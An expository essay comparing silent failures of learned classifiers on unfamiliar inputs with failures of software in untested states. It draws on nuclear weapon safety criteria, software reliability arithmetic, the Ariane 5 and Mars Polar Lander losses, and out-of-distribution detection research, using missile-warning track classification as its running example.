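# Silent failure of learned models on unfamiliar inputs, compared with untested states in software

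## Predictable failure, software and learned models

A learned model's behaviour comes from fitting numerical parameters to data, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote. Either can fail silently, returning a wrong output in the normal form with no sign that it is wrong. Learned models are prone to this when an input is unlike their training data. Programs are prone to it in untested states, which are combinations of input and stored values that can occur in use but that no test exercised. Software engineers have faced untested states for decades. Unfamiliar inputs may pose the same problem for learned models or a harder one, and the difference matters most where a single wrong output could be catastrophic.

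Nuclear weapon safety is a strict standard for comparing software with learned models. Engineers in that field accept that any safety device will fail under enough heat or force, but they require it to fail predictably, even in an accident that nobody foresaw.

### The nuclear safety standard

In the earliest nuclear bombs, crews kept the fissile material apart from the high explosive until shortly before use, so no accident before then could produce a nuclear explosion. The sealed-pit weapons of the late 1950s lacked that protection because they left the factory with the fissile material already inside, and their designers at first relied on guesses about what an accident would do. Donnell (2011) describes two of these guesses in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, which is responsible for the non-nuclear parts of American weapons. Designers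 assumed that soldered joints would come open and that a short circuit to ground would leave a dud, but some short circuits could lead to further faults and a more dangerous weapon.

Accidents showed that such guesses were unreliable. When a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961, two bombs fell from it, and a bomb falling from a disintegrating aircraft goes through much the same motions as one released on purpose. In December 1964 a B-58 carrying five nuclear weapons slid off an icy taxiway at Bunker Hill air base in Indiana and caught fire. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) reports that the weapons' designers had not anticipated this combination of extreme cold and intense heat. Later tests found that cables, circuit boards and safety switches behaved unpredictably in such conditions and could let electricity through to the weapon's charging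 circuits. Donnell also counts 25 switches of an early type that operated inadvertently without a crash between 1961 and 1981, through malfunction or human error. No American accident has produced a nuclear detonation, but the record gave engineers little reason to credit the design for that.

After crashes at Palomares in Spain (1966) and Thule in Greenland (1968) scattered radioactive material, Carl Walske, chair of the Defense Department's Military Liaison Committee, set numerical limits in a letter of March 1968. The Walske criteria, as Wolfgang reproduces them, cap the probability of a premature nuclear detonation at:

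- one in a billion per weapon over its lifetime, in normal environments;
- one in a million per weapon per accident, in abnormal environments.

The weapon must remain fully reliable in a normal environment. In an abnormal one, such as a fire, a lightning strike or submersion, it need not work but must stay safe. The limits apply to malfunctions of the weapon's own components, not the radars, satellites and command networks around it. They cover the period before the weapon receives the prearm signal, which must come before any arming or firing step. They concern nuclear yield, so they exclude a conventional explosion that scatters plutonium. *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process* (Brewer, 2018) lists the same two figures half a century later. The U.S. Department of Energy's order *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) now governs the wider programme.

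Sandia's engineers try to meet the limits with three principles. *Isolation* means predictably separating the parts essential to detonation from any energy that could set them off, which designers do with a barrier. An authorised launch must still get energy through, so the barrier contains strong links, which are switches built to survive accidents and to stay locked until they receive one particular signal. *Incompatibility* means that this signal must use energy or information that nothing will duplicate inadvertently. Wolfgang's example of a bad choice is 440-volt three-phase power, because commercial supplies commonly use it. Hoover, in *The unique signal concept for detonation safety in nuclear weapons*, adds that accidental duplication must be highly unlikely even in "ill-defined abnormal environments".

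*Inoperability* is needed because no barrier lasts forever. Some part that the weapon needs in order to fire, called the weak link, must stop working permanently before isolation fails. In an example from Donnell, the weak link is a capacitor that fails at 300°F (about 150°C), while the strong link, which keeps stray energy out, holds until 1,100°F (about 590°C). In a fire, the capacitor fails first, so any energy that later gets past the strong link cannot detonate the weapon. Wolfgang compares this to asking which melts sooner in a fire, a steel combination lock or an ice cream bar. If the accident is a fallen power line with no fire, the weak link stays intact and safety depends on the strong links alone.

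The designer in this example needs to know in what order two parts fail. The cause and duration of the fire do not affect the argument, but its direction does, because a flame from one side could heat the strong link first. Donnell therefore assumes the worst-case direction. In this sense, assured safety holds "regardless of accident scenario", in Donnell's phrase, including scenarios that the design never took into account. Accidents can combine fire, crushing, shock and electricity in any order, and no list of them will be complete.

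Donnell defines "predictable" as certain to happen on the basis of knowledge and experience, and requires that the knowledge rest on attributes that engineers can identify, analyse, test, control and verify, such as a melting point or tensile strength. Brewer shows with a small calculation that tests alone would not be enough. The usual design has three safety subsystems, each with a failure probability of at most one in a thousand. If their failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is at most one in a billion. For an accident, engineers assume that one subsystem is lost, and the probability that the other two fail is at most one in a million. Yet for one set of conditions, about 700 tests without a failure would establish only 50 per cent confidence that a single subsystem meets the one-in-a-thousand limit, since a device that fails exactly that often would pass 700 trials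 about half the time.

Nobody has measured the Walske figures. Brewer acknowledges that engineers *assert* them, based on physical first principles, limited testing, quality control and expert judgement, and a separately funded department at Sandia exists to challenge the assertion. The standard lies less in the numbers than in the kind of argument behind them, which describes a mechanism simple enough that its behaviour in any accident follows from known properties of materials. Comparing software or learned models with this standard means asking whether a similar account is available for them.

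### Program states

A program's state consists of all the values it holds at a given moment and the point it has reached in its instructions. Each new input moves the program from one state to another. Epifanovskaya (2022), in *When Software Bugs Go Nuclear*, calculates that a very small program with four variables, each of which can take 2³² values, has 2¹²⁸ possible combinations of values. Testing a thousand combinations a second would take about 10²⁸ years. Epifanovskaya, a former systems engineer in the American nuclear weapons complex, concludes that ordinary software testing cannot show that a digital weapon meets the Walske criteria.

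Most of those combinations are harmless or never arise. Failures come from the few that do arise and that the programmer did not anticipate. Suppose a program has a written rule that labels an object in the sky a missile if it climbs very high without reaching orbital speed. The program stores the last altitude it received. If the sensor drops out for a few seconds and the program has no instruction for that case, it may keep applying the rule to the old altitude. The label would still arrive on time and in the usual format, but it may be wrong. Epifanovskaya gives the real example of Toyota's electronic throttle control. In 2013 a jury found, based on expert testimony, that an unforeseen state in the software had caused cars to accelerate without the driver's command.

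### Classifiers and confidence scores

A classifier is a learned model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. The running example is a classifier that labels sensor tracks as missile, aircraft or satellite. A track is a series of radar or infrared detections that appear to come from one object.

Its input is a list of numbers that describe the track, such as speed, altitude and brightness. The classifier combines these numbers with its parameters, of which there may be thousands or billions, through a long sequence of multiplications, additions and other simple operations. Out come three numbers called logits, one for each label. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and a higher one counts in favour of its label. To turn the logits z₁, z₂ and z₃ into something that looks like probabilities, designers commonly apply the softmax formula:

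pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)]

Each p lies between 0 and 1, and the three add up to 1. Suppose the logits for a track are 4 for missile, 1 for aircraft and 0.5 for satellite. Softmax gives about 0.926, 0.046 and 0.028. The classifier labels the track "missile", and its confidence score is the largest of the three values, 92.6 per cent. People read this score as the probability that the label is right.

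Training sets the values of the parameters. Engineers collect tracks whose true labels they know and start from arbitrary parameters. For each example they compute a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the value that softmax gives to the true label. The penalty is near zero when that value is near 1 and grows without limit as the value approaches 0. An algorithm then changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty, and repeats this many times. Nobody writes down what distinguishes a missile from a satellite. The penalty covers only the examples in the collection. Statisticians treat these examples as draws from a probability distribution, the training distribution, and call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution.

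Suppose the next track belongs to a high-altitude balloon, and the training collection had no balloons in it. The formula has no fourth value for "none of these". The three values must add up to 1, so one label must get at least a third and may get nearly everything. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits. If the balloon's logits are −2, −5 and −5.5, low for every label, the differences are the same as in the first example, and the confidence score is again 92.6 per cent. An operator who sees only the label and the score cannot tell the two cases apart. How often trained classifiers behave this way has to be measured, because it does not follow from the formula alone.

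Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, describes a real counterpart to this example, a US Space Force project to sort missile-warning tracks into real and false with machine learning. Acceptance for operational use was then planned for 2025. Space Force personnel were tracking more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event, or about five real events a month. In a trial on more than 100,000 tracks, the software could remove 80 per cent of the false ones without discarding any real event. The result is useful for tracks like those in the trial. But if the trial had the same mix as daily operations, it contained only about 80 real events, and none would have involved a new type of missile.

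### Two questions

Is a learned model's failure on unfamiliar inputs the same problem as a program's failure in an untested state, and can a warning signal make up for it? The signal might be a low confidence score or the output of an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, a separate procedure that scores each input and raises a warning when the score suggests that the input is OOD. If such warnings were dependable, a detector might do for a classifier something like what a weak link does for a warhead.

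People who work on nuclear command and early warning have practical reasons to ask whether a learned model's failures can be predicted. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) describes the present American warning systems as semi-automated: machines detect and track possible launches, and human operators interpret the results. Agahi thinks AI could help those operators rule out false alarms and spot faulty sensors, but could also give them assessments that leave out important uncertainties. The retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan emphasizes the second possibility, arguing in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026) that the gravest risks may come less from giving AI authority over weapons than from its influence on what commanders believe to be true. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe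 Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams doubts that reviewers can still assume the technology in these systems can be adequately tested. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson goes further and would keep AI out of nuclear systems altogether.

*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) relays a CNN report that in spring 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to write an intelligence report. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military prepared to intercept the ship by force. The false output looked like a normal one, but nothing in the story links the error to an unfamiliar input.

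The question about warnings also arises in procurement. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has asked companies for software that fuses radar, satellite and intelligence data and displays the result within five seconds, preferably two. The software would produce "confidence-scored alerts", some for analysts to review and some for automated workflows.

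## Untested states in software

Computer scientists who study dependability distinguish a flaw in a system from its visible effect. A *fault* is a defect in a program or its design that can lie dormant for years. An *error* is the wrong value that the program holds once it reaches a state in which the defect matters. A *failure* occurs if that value affects what the program delivers to its users or to other machines. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, treats faults, errors and failures as the threats to a dependable system.

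In the program that labels missiles by a written rule, the fault is the lack of an instruction for a sensor dropout, the error is an outdated altitude in memory, and the failure is a wrong label. The *untested state* is the combination of the missing signal and the outdated altitude.

A program can have untested states even when tests run every line of its code. Suppose engineers try this program on a thousand tracks, always with a working sensor. Each test may run every line, including the one that applies the rule to the altitude, but no test applies the rule to an old altitude.

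A software failure in an untested state differs from a hardware breakdown because programs do not wear out or melt as switches do. Butler and Finelli write in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software faults are present from the start, and that a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. A wrong requirement is a separate problem. The program may then meet its specification in every state, tested or not, but the specification itself is wrong, so more tests against it would not reveal the mistake.

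### How many states there are

Even a program that stores nothing can have too many cases to test. One that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible input pairs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. Stored values multiply the number of cases further, as in Epifanovskaya's example of four variables.

Some useful programs are small enough to test on every input. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, describes tests at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory on a control algorithm already in service. The laboratory's equipment ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, and most of that time was spent checking the answers. A program that takes three 8-bit integers and three yes-or-no flags has about 134 million possible inputs, and a 32-core machine could try them all within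 a day at this rate. Tests can therefore cover every case for a safety function this small, as long as it has no hidden stored values.

An operating system's behaviour can depend on everything that has happened since it started. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, considers it very unlikely that the exact sequence of inputs from start-up to shutdown will ever occur twice. Engineers may not know all the inputs, either. Ladkin describes a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended.

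### What testing can establish

Testers who cannot try every state can still take a sample. If they draw their test inputs from the operational profile, meaning the frequencies with which different inputs occur in actual use, they can estimate how often a program will fail without knowing which states are to blame. The program itself need not involve any chance. Its inputs arrive unpredictably, so Butler and Finelli assign each input a small probability p of producing a failure. The probability of at least one failure in n inputs is

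P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a steady stream of inputs and a small p, this is very close to 1 − exp(−t/μ), where t is the running time and μ is the mean time to failure. Butler and Finelli apply the formula to a typical requirement for life-critical systems, a category in which they include aircraft control and the arming of nuclear warheads. The requirement is a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a 10-hour mission. Their calculation has three steps:

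1. With P = 10⁻⁹ and t = 10 hours, μ is 10 divided by 10⁻⁹, or 10¹⁰ hours.
2. Engineers who test one copy of the system would therefore wait 10¹⁰ hours on average for a single failure, or about 1.14 million years.
3. Testing several copies side by side divides the wait by the number of copies. It falls to about 114,000 years with ten copies and to 114 years with 10,000.

Even this is optimistic, since an estimate based on one failure is very rough. Budgets for such expensive systems rarely allow more than ten copies.

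Programs that rarely receive input are easier to test. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers can get through centuries of daily inputs in an afternoon, and Butler and Finelli's 1.14 million years fall to about 16 months. Testing can't be shortened this way for a flight-control program that takes ten inputs a second, or for software that processes a continuous stream of radar data.

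Engineers can also ask how long a program must run without failing before they can trust it. If the true failure rate is λ per hour, the probability of T hours without a failure is exp(−λT), which drops to 5 per cent when λT is about 3 and to 1 per cent when it is about 4.6. Ladkin therefore gives the rule that 3 × 10ˣ failure-free hours support a claimed rate below 10⁻ˣ per hour at 95 per cent confidence, and 4.6 × 10ˣ hours support it at 99 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, a claim of 10⁻⁹ per hour needs three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. For a device that acts only on demand, the same rule applies to demands instead of hours. Brewer's 700 trials of a nuclear safety subsystem come from the same reasoning at 50 per cent confidence; 95 per cent would require 3,000.

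Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar result by a different method. They show that if an observer with no prior opinion sees a program run for t₀ hours without failing, the observer should assign a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) to it running for another t hours without failing. After a thousand hours without failure, the program therefore has a 50% chance of lasting another thousand, but only about one chance in a thousand of lasting another million. Claiming higher reliability requires strong prior beliefs based on other evidence, such as experience with similar products, and Littlewood and Strigini doubt that the evidence for most software supports such beliefs.

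The failure-free rule holds only if inputs occur with the same frequencies in testing as in use, because reliability depends on the environment as well as the program. Ladkin gives the example of software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. That combination never appears in the maker's records, but a customer's equipment occasionally produces it, and each time the software stops doing its normal job. Although the customer's inputs otherwise match the records, the long failure-free history is no evidence about how the software handles that combination.

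The chance of a failure must also not depend on how long the program has been running, and testers must detect every failure. They will count a silent failure as a success unless they have an independent way of knowing the right answer.

Running enough tests can be easier than choosing representative ones. Suppose a small program guarded a nuclear weapon and had to meet the Walske limit for accidents, a one-in-a-million chance of failure. By Ashmore's figures, 4.61 million successful tests would show with 99 per cent confidence that the program met the limit, and one processor core could run them in about four hours. But the tests would have to include different kinds of accident in the proportions in which they really occur, and nobody knows those proportions.

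### Rare faults and redundant versions

Testing also improves a program, because engineers repair the faults they find. The faults that cause the most failures tend to turn up first, and the ones that remain are harder to find. Littlewood and Strigini report that about a third of the faults in Edward Adams's 1984 data from large IBM systems each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Hatton adds that around 2 per cent of the faults caused most of the observed failures. If 5,000 copies of a program run continuously, a fault that appears once in 5,000 years of execution will appear in one of the copies about once a year.

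For the same reason, extra testing brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while its estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated a similar trend for an experimental program and found that engineers would have to remove 23 faults before it met the 10⁻⁹ standard. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Their calculation assumes that every repair works, although a repair can introduce a new fault.

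Engineers commonly get high reliability from unreliable hardware by installing several copies of a component. Identical copies of a program would all fail in the same state, so designers sometimes ask separate teams to write different versions from one specification and use a voting mechanism to choose the majority answer. Suppose each of three versions gives a wrong output once in a million executions. If they fail independently, the probability that at least two fail together is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or 3 × 10⁻¹². At one execution a second, the chance of a system failure within an hour is about one in a hundred million. Testing each version to the one-in-a-million level would take only about five weeks.

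Without independence, the chance of failure in that hour could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred. Engineers can give physical reasons, such as separate power supplies and electrical isolation, for expecting pieces of hardware to fail independently. Programming mistakes come from human reasoning, and Butler and Finelli see little hope of deriving the pattern of those mistakes from any basic law. Littlewood and Strigini explain why even programs written by teams that never communicate should be expected to fail together. Some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others, so if one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard and another version is more likely to fail on it too.

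In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Later experiments also found that using separate versions improves reliability, but by much less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

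Butler and Finelli show why a long trial could not establish that a particular set of versions fails independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, they would fail together about once in three billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in ten million hours, which is hundreds of times as often. A century of testing is less than a million hours, so it would most likely show no joint failure, and the engineers would not discover that their estimate was badly wrong.

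Brewer's one-in-a-billion figure for nuclear weapons also assumes independence, but weapon designers can argue for it from the properties of materials.

By the early 1990s, some authorities had stopped asking for numerical error rates for software. Littlewood and Strigini quote civil aircraft guidance that set none, on the grounds that no available method could support one. British nuclear guidance allowed numbers, but a safety analysis could not assume that critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. By Ladkin's rule, about 30,000 successful demands would support that figure. Formal proof can cover states that no test reaches, but it shows only that software meets its specification. In two well-known spacecraft losses, the specification was incomplete.

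### Ariane 5

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about half a minute after lift-off. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference systems, two identical units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One part of it aligned the sensors before launch and had no use in flight, but it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off because on Ariane 4 this had let ground crews quickly restart an interrupted countdown.

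The alignment code converted a 64-bit number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, whose maximum value is 32,767. The number always fitted on Ariane 4 flights, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number became too large. The conversion raised an exception, a signal that an operation has gone wrong, and the specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any exception. The backup unit failed first, and the active unit failed for the same reason less than a tenth of a second later. The active unit then sent out diagnostic data, which the rocket's main computer used as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

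The conversion had run on earlier flights, but this state had not been tested. The unit detected the exception and reported it, so the failure was not silent at first. It became silent one step later, when the main computer processed the diagnostic data as measurements.

The code had a fault in the sense that the conversion had no protection against large values. Engineers had identified seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the processor's workload below 80 per cent, and because they believed these values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Their belief about horizontal velocity was correct for Ariane 4.

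The requirements were also at fault, because the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification for the units. Nobody tested the units on that trajectory. A ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the problem, and simulations after the accident reproduced it. The shutdown rule was also based on the assumption that exceptions would come from random hardware breakdowns, which a backup unit could cover.

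The Board attributes the loss to "specification and design errors". Both kinds of error came from assumptions about the environment, most importantly that a range of values safe on the old rocket would also be safe on the new one.

### Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander during its descent on 3 December 1999. The lander sent no data on the way down, so the cause is uncertain. *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, the report of a Jet Propulsion Laboratory review board, gives early engine shutdown as the likely cause. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists other causes that the board could not rule out, including a heat shield damaged by a micrometeoroid and a landing site too rough for the lander's design.

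Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown, because the engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of it or the lander might tip over. The legs opened at an altitude of about 1,500 metres. In tests, opening the legs usually produced a false touchdown signal, typically lasting between 5 and 33 milliseconds. The software sampled each sensor every 10 milliseconds. After two positive readings in a row, it set a stored indicator to "true", and it had no instruction to reset it.

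At 40 metres the software began to act on the indicator. It first checked for broken sensors by looking for any that still gave a positive signal. The false signal had ended about a minute earlier, so the sensor passed the check, but the indicator was still "true". Those conditions were enough to stop the engines, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres a second (50 miles an hour).

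If this is what happened, the failure was silent, because the software issued its normal shutdown command. The dangerous state combined a correct sensor reading with an incorrect stored value. Engineers had tested the software with a sensor stuck permanently on, which it correctly ignored, but not with a signal that came and went. In a June 1998 test, they opened the legs with the touchdown software running, but the sensors were wired wrongly, and they did not repeat the test after correcting the wiring. A test engineer discovered the fault by chance during work on a lander planned for 2001, after pressing a touchdown button too early, releasing it and later seeing the engines shut down prematurely.

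Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, uses this loss to argue that accidents can happen without any component failing. The noise from the legs was normal and the software met its requirements, but the designers had not accounted for how the two would interact.

The requirements for the whole system forbade any use of the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a figure that engineers later raised to 40. They omitted this requirement when they transferred the others to the software requirements document. The program therefore met the software requirements but violated those for the whole system.

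The project team also had knowledge of the environment. A leg test on 16 June 1997 had shown the false signals two weeks before the review of the touchdown code, but the reviewers did not consider them. Of the three possible locations for the fault, the software requirements fit the evidence best, even though the repair for the 2001 lander was a single line of code that reset the indicator. Engineers wrote the tests to check the requirements in the software document, so they had no reason to test the requirement in the missing sentence, although such a test could have caught the fault.

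## Distribution shift and confident wrong answers

Ariane 5, and probably the Mars Polar Lander, failed in conditions that the software's requirements did not cover. A learned model depends in a similar way on its training examples, which cover some conditions and leave out others. Statisticians describe the difference between training and use with probabilities. Let x be an input, such as a sensor track, and y its correct label. The training distribution assigns a probability p(x, y) to each combination, which splits in two ways:

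p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y)

p(x) is the frequency of each input, and p(y | x) is the probability of each label for that input. p(y) is the frequency of each label, and p(x | y) is the frequency of each input among those with that label. A *distribution shift* is any difference between p(x, y) in training and p(x, y) in use.

### Kinds of shift

Researchers name the kinds of shift after what changes. For the classifier that labels tracks as missile, aircraft or satellite, they would look like this:

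- *Covariate shift*: p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. The sensors start to watch a new region, where most objects cross their view at a shallow angle.
- *Label shift*: p(y) changes but p(x | y) does not. A war begins and missiles become more common, though they look the same as before.
- *Concept shift*: p(y | x) changes but p(x) does not. A country starts to launch satellites on a rocket that used to carry only warheads, so the same early track now has a different correct label.
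- *Semantic shift*: the correct label never occurred in training. A balloon appears.

Researchers do not agree on the names for these shifts. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines covariate, label and concept shift by these formulas, but also counts a new class as label shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses "semantic shift" for new classes. According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, most researchers use "out-of-distribution" to mean only semantic shift.

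Covariate shift often has ordinary causes. Hodge and colleagues list a camera that starts producing blurred pictures, fog thicker than the designers expected, a car built for American roads but driven in Britain, and a software module that assumes Celsius when the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit.

If engineers know how conditions will change, they can sometimes predict the effect on a model's success rate. In *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, O'Brien, Goble and colleagues (2019) divide the possible conditions into regions, measure a model's success rate in each, and weight each rate by how often the region will occur in use. Suppose a vision model for cars is right in 99 per cent of dry scenes and 80 per cent of rainy ones. If 95 per cent of the test scenes are dry, it scores about 98 per cent overall. In a city where 40 per cent of scenes are rainy, the same model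 will be right only about 91 per cent of the time, although its answer to any particular scene has not changed.

O'Brien and colleagues used 100,000 test runs of a simulated robot to accurately predict its success rate in different conditions. But to use their method, testers need at least one test in every region of those conditions and must know how often each region occurs. If no test included a balloon, for example, the method can't estimate the success rate with balloons. Software testers face the same requirement when they draw tests from an operational profile.

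Label shift changes the correct probability for the same track. Suppose a certain pattern is 1,000 times as common among real missile events as among false alarms. The Space Force project that Sodders described had about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. The odds that a track with this pattern is real are then 1,000 to 1,200, a probability of about 45 per cent. If real events became ten times as common, the probability would rise to about 89 per cent, but a classifier that had learned the old mix would still give 45 per cent.

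### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on where it came from, not on whether the model answers it correctly. A model can answer an OOD input correctly or get an in-distribution input wrong.

A model may give wrong answers even on in-distribution inputs if they are very rare. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic sign that appears in only a few training images, so the model may not learn it. By contrast, a Chinese sign is outside the conditions that designers planned for when they built a car for the European market. Li and colleagues likewise distinguish an outlier, which may come from a sparse part of the training distribution, from an input that belongs to a different distribution.

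Sometimes it is impossible to tell from an input alone whether it came from the training distribution or is out-of-distribution (OOD). In an example from Li and colleagues, the training values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and the OOD values follow one of the same width centred on 2, so a value of 1 is equally likely under both.

A model can also answer an unfamiliar input correctly. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, states that a model "cannot make correct predictions outside its training set". This is true of inputs from a new class, because the model has no label for them, but not of covariate shift. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues blurred satellite and aerial images to imitate the motion of the satellite or aircraft. At the middle of five levels of blur, the average accuracy of 16 models was still 66 per cent,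 down from 84.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines a perfect OOD monitor as one that returns 0 for every input from the training distribution and 1 for every other input. This definition does not involve the model, so a perfect monitor would give the same warnings for an excellent classifier as for a useless one.

Under concept shift, a model can mislabel an input that looks entirely familiar. Once the country in the example uses its old missile rocket to launch satellites, a track may closely match hundreds of training examples and still get the wrong label. Nothing in the track would trigger an OOD detector.

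Adversarial examples, which are deliberately altered inputs, fit the definition awkwardly because the alteration is very small and the input stays close to familiar data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) still class them as OOD in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, because natural data typically do not contain these alterations.

Confident errors also occur without distribution shift. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) reports several on medical images from the same source as the training data. In one severe case, the classifier's internal features placed a misclassified skin lesion deep among the benign ones, possibly because of a sampling error in the dataset.

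### Confidence far from the training data

Hein and colleagues proved that neural network classifiers built from ReLU units give very high confidence scores to inputs far enough from the training data. A ReLU unit replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. A network of these units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input, a weighted sum of the input's numbers plus a constant.

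The proof takes an input x and moves it outwards along a straight line by multiplying it by a larger and larger number α:

1. There are finitely many regions, and a straight line that leaves one of them can never re-enter it. Beyond some distance, the line must therefore stay in a single region.
2. In that region, the gap between the highest logit and any other is αd + c, where d and c are constants.
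3. In almost every direction d is greater than zero, so the gap grows without limit and softmax gives the top label a value ever closer to 1.

With two labels, the confidence score is 1 / [1 + exp(−gap)]. If c is zero and the gap at some point is 2, the score there is 0.88. Five times as far out, the gap is 10 and the score is 0.99995, even though the input is less like anything in the training data.

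Temperature scaling, a common correction for confidence scores, cannot remove this effect. It divides every logit by a constant T, which engineers choose so that the scores match the model's accuracy on familiar data. If T is 5, a gap of 10 between two logits shrinks to 2, but moving the input five times further out brings it back to 10.

Some learned models instead become less confident far from their training data. Radial basis function networks compute their logits from the input's distance to each training example. Hein and colleagues proved that these logits approach zero far from all the examples, so a network with three labels would give each a probability of about one third.

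The theorem about ReLU networks assumes that inputs can be arbitrarily large, but real sensor readings have limits, such as the usual range of 0 to 1 for pixel brightness. To see how much this matters, Hein and colleagues took images of random noise and multiplied the pixel values until a classifier's confidence reached 99.9 per cent. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 28 for a classifier of house numbers. Most of the resulting images had pixel values outside the permitted range, so the researchers cut those values back to the nearest limit. For each of four classifiers, confidence remained above 95 per cent on at least 98.7 per cent of these images.

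The limit on pixel values therefore did not prevent confident answers to noise, although the researchers had searched for the images that produced them. On noise images they had not scaled up in this way, the four classifiers' average scores ranged from 46 to 83 per cent.

### Features that separate the training classes

A classifier can also be confidently wrong about an input that lies well within the range of its training data. The training penalty falls when the model separates the training classes from one another, so the model learns whichever features do that. Features that would distinguish all of those classes from something else do not affect the penalty. Li and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs, which may confidently mislabel an airplane if the picture contains one of the features it uses to do so.

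Suppose none of the aircraft in the track classifier's training data flew above 20 kilometres, and none of the missiles moved as fast as a satellite in orbit. The classifier can then get a perfect score by using only height to rule out aircraft and speed to rule out satellites. A balloon drifting at 35 kilometres is too high for an aircraft and too slow for a satellite, so the classifier labels it a missile with high confidence. More tracks of the same three kinds would not correct this error, because height and speed already separate them.

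Li and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and testing it on dogs. The classifier's internal features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats. A standard measure of distance from the training data, applied to these features, was barely better than chance at detecting the dogs.

Designers can add a "something else" label, but they have to find examples of it. Li and colleagues trained another classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". The extra label worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not reliably for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

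In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos and colleagues used "shortcut" for a rule that works on standard tests but fails in other conditions, such as recognising cows by the grass around them. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues showed that training data often do not determine which rule a model will follow. They trained sets of models that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The models in a set did about equally well on ordinary test data, but their results differed on harder tests, such as retinal images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

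One track classifier might therefore rely on height and another on brightness, and the difference might not show in ordinary tests, but only when a balloon appeared. Lehmann and colleagues found a comparable effect in 2026. They ranked their 16 models by accuracy on clear images, then compared that order with the order on degraded images. The rank correlation was 0.39 under a medium level of simulated cloud (1 would mean the same order) and only 0.05 under simulated sensor noise. This is a looser test of underspecification, because the models also differed in design and in the data their developers had used.

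### Silent failure

A component fails silently when its output meets three conditions:

- The output is wrong by a standard independent of the component, such as a specification or the object's true identity.
- It has the normal form, including the right type and range of values, and arrives on time.
- Nothing else in the component's behaviour marks it as wrong, such as an error message or a confidence score low enough to prompt a review.

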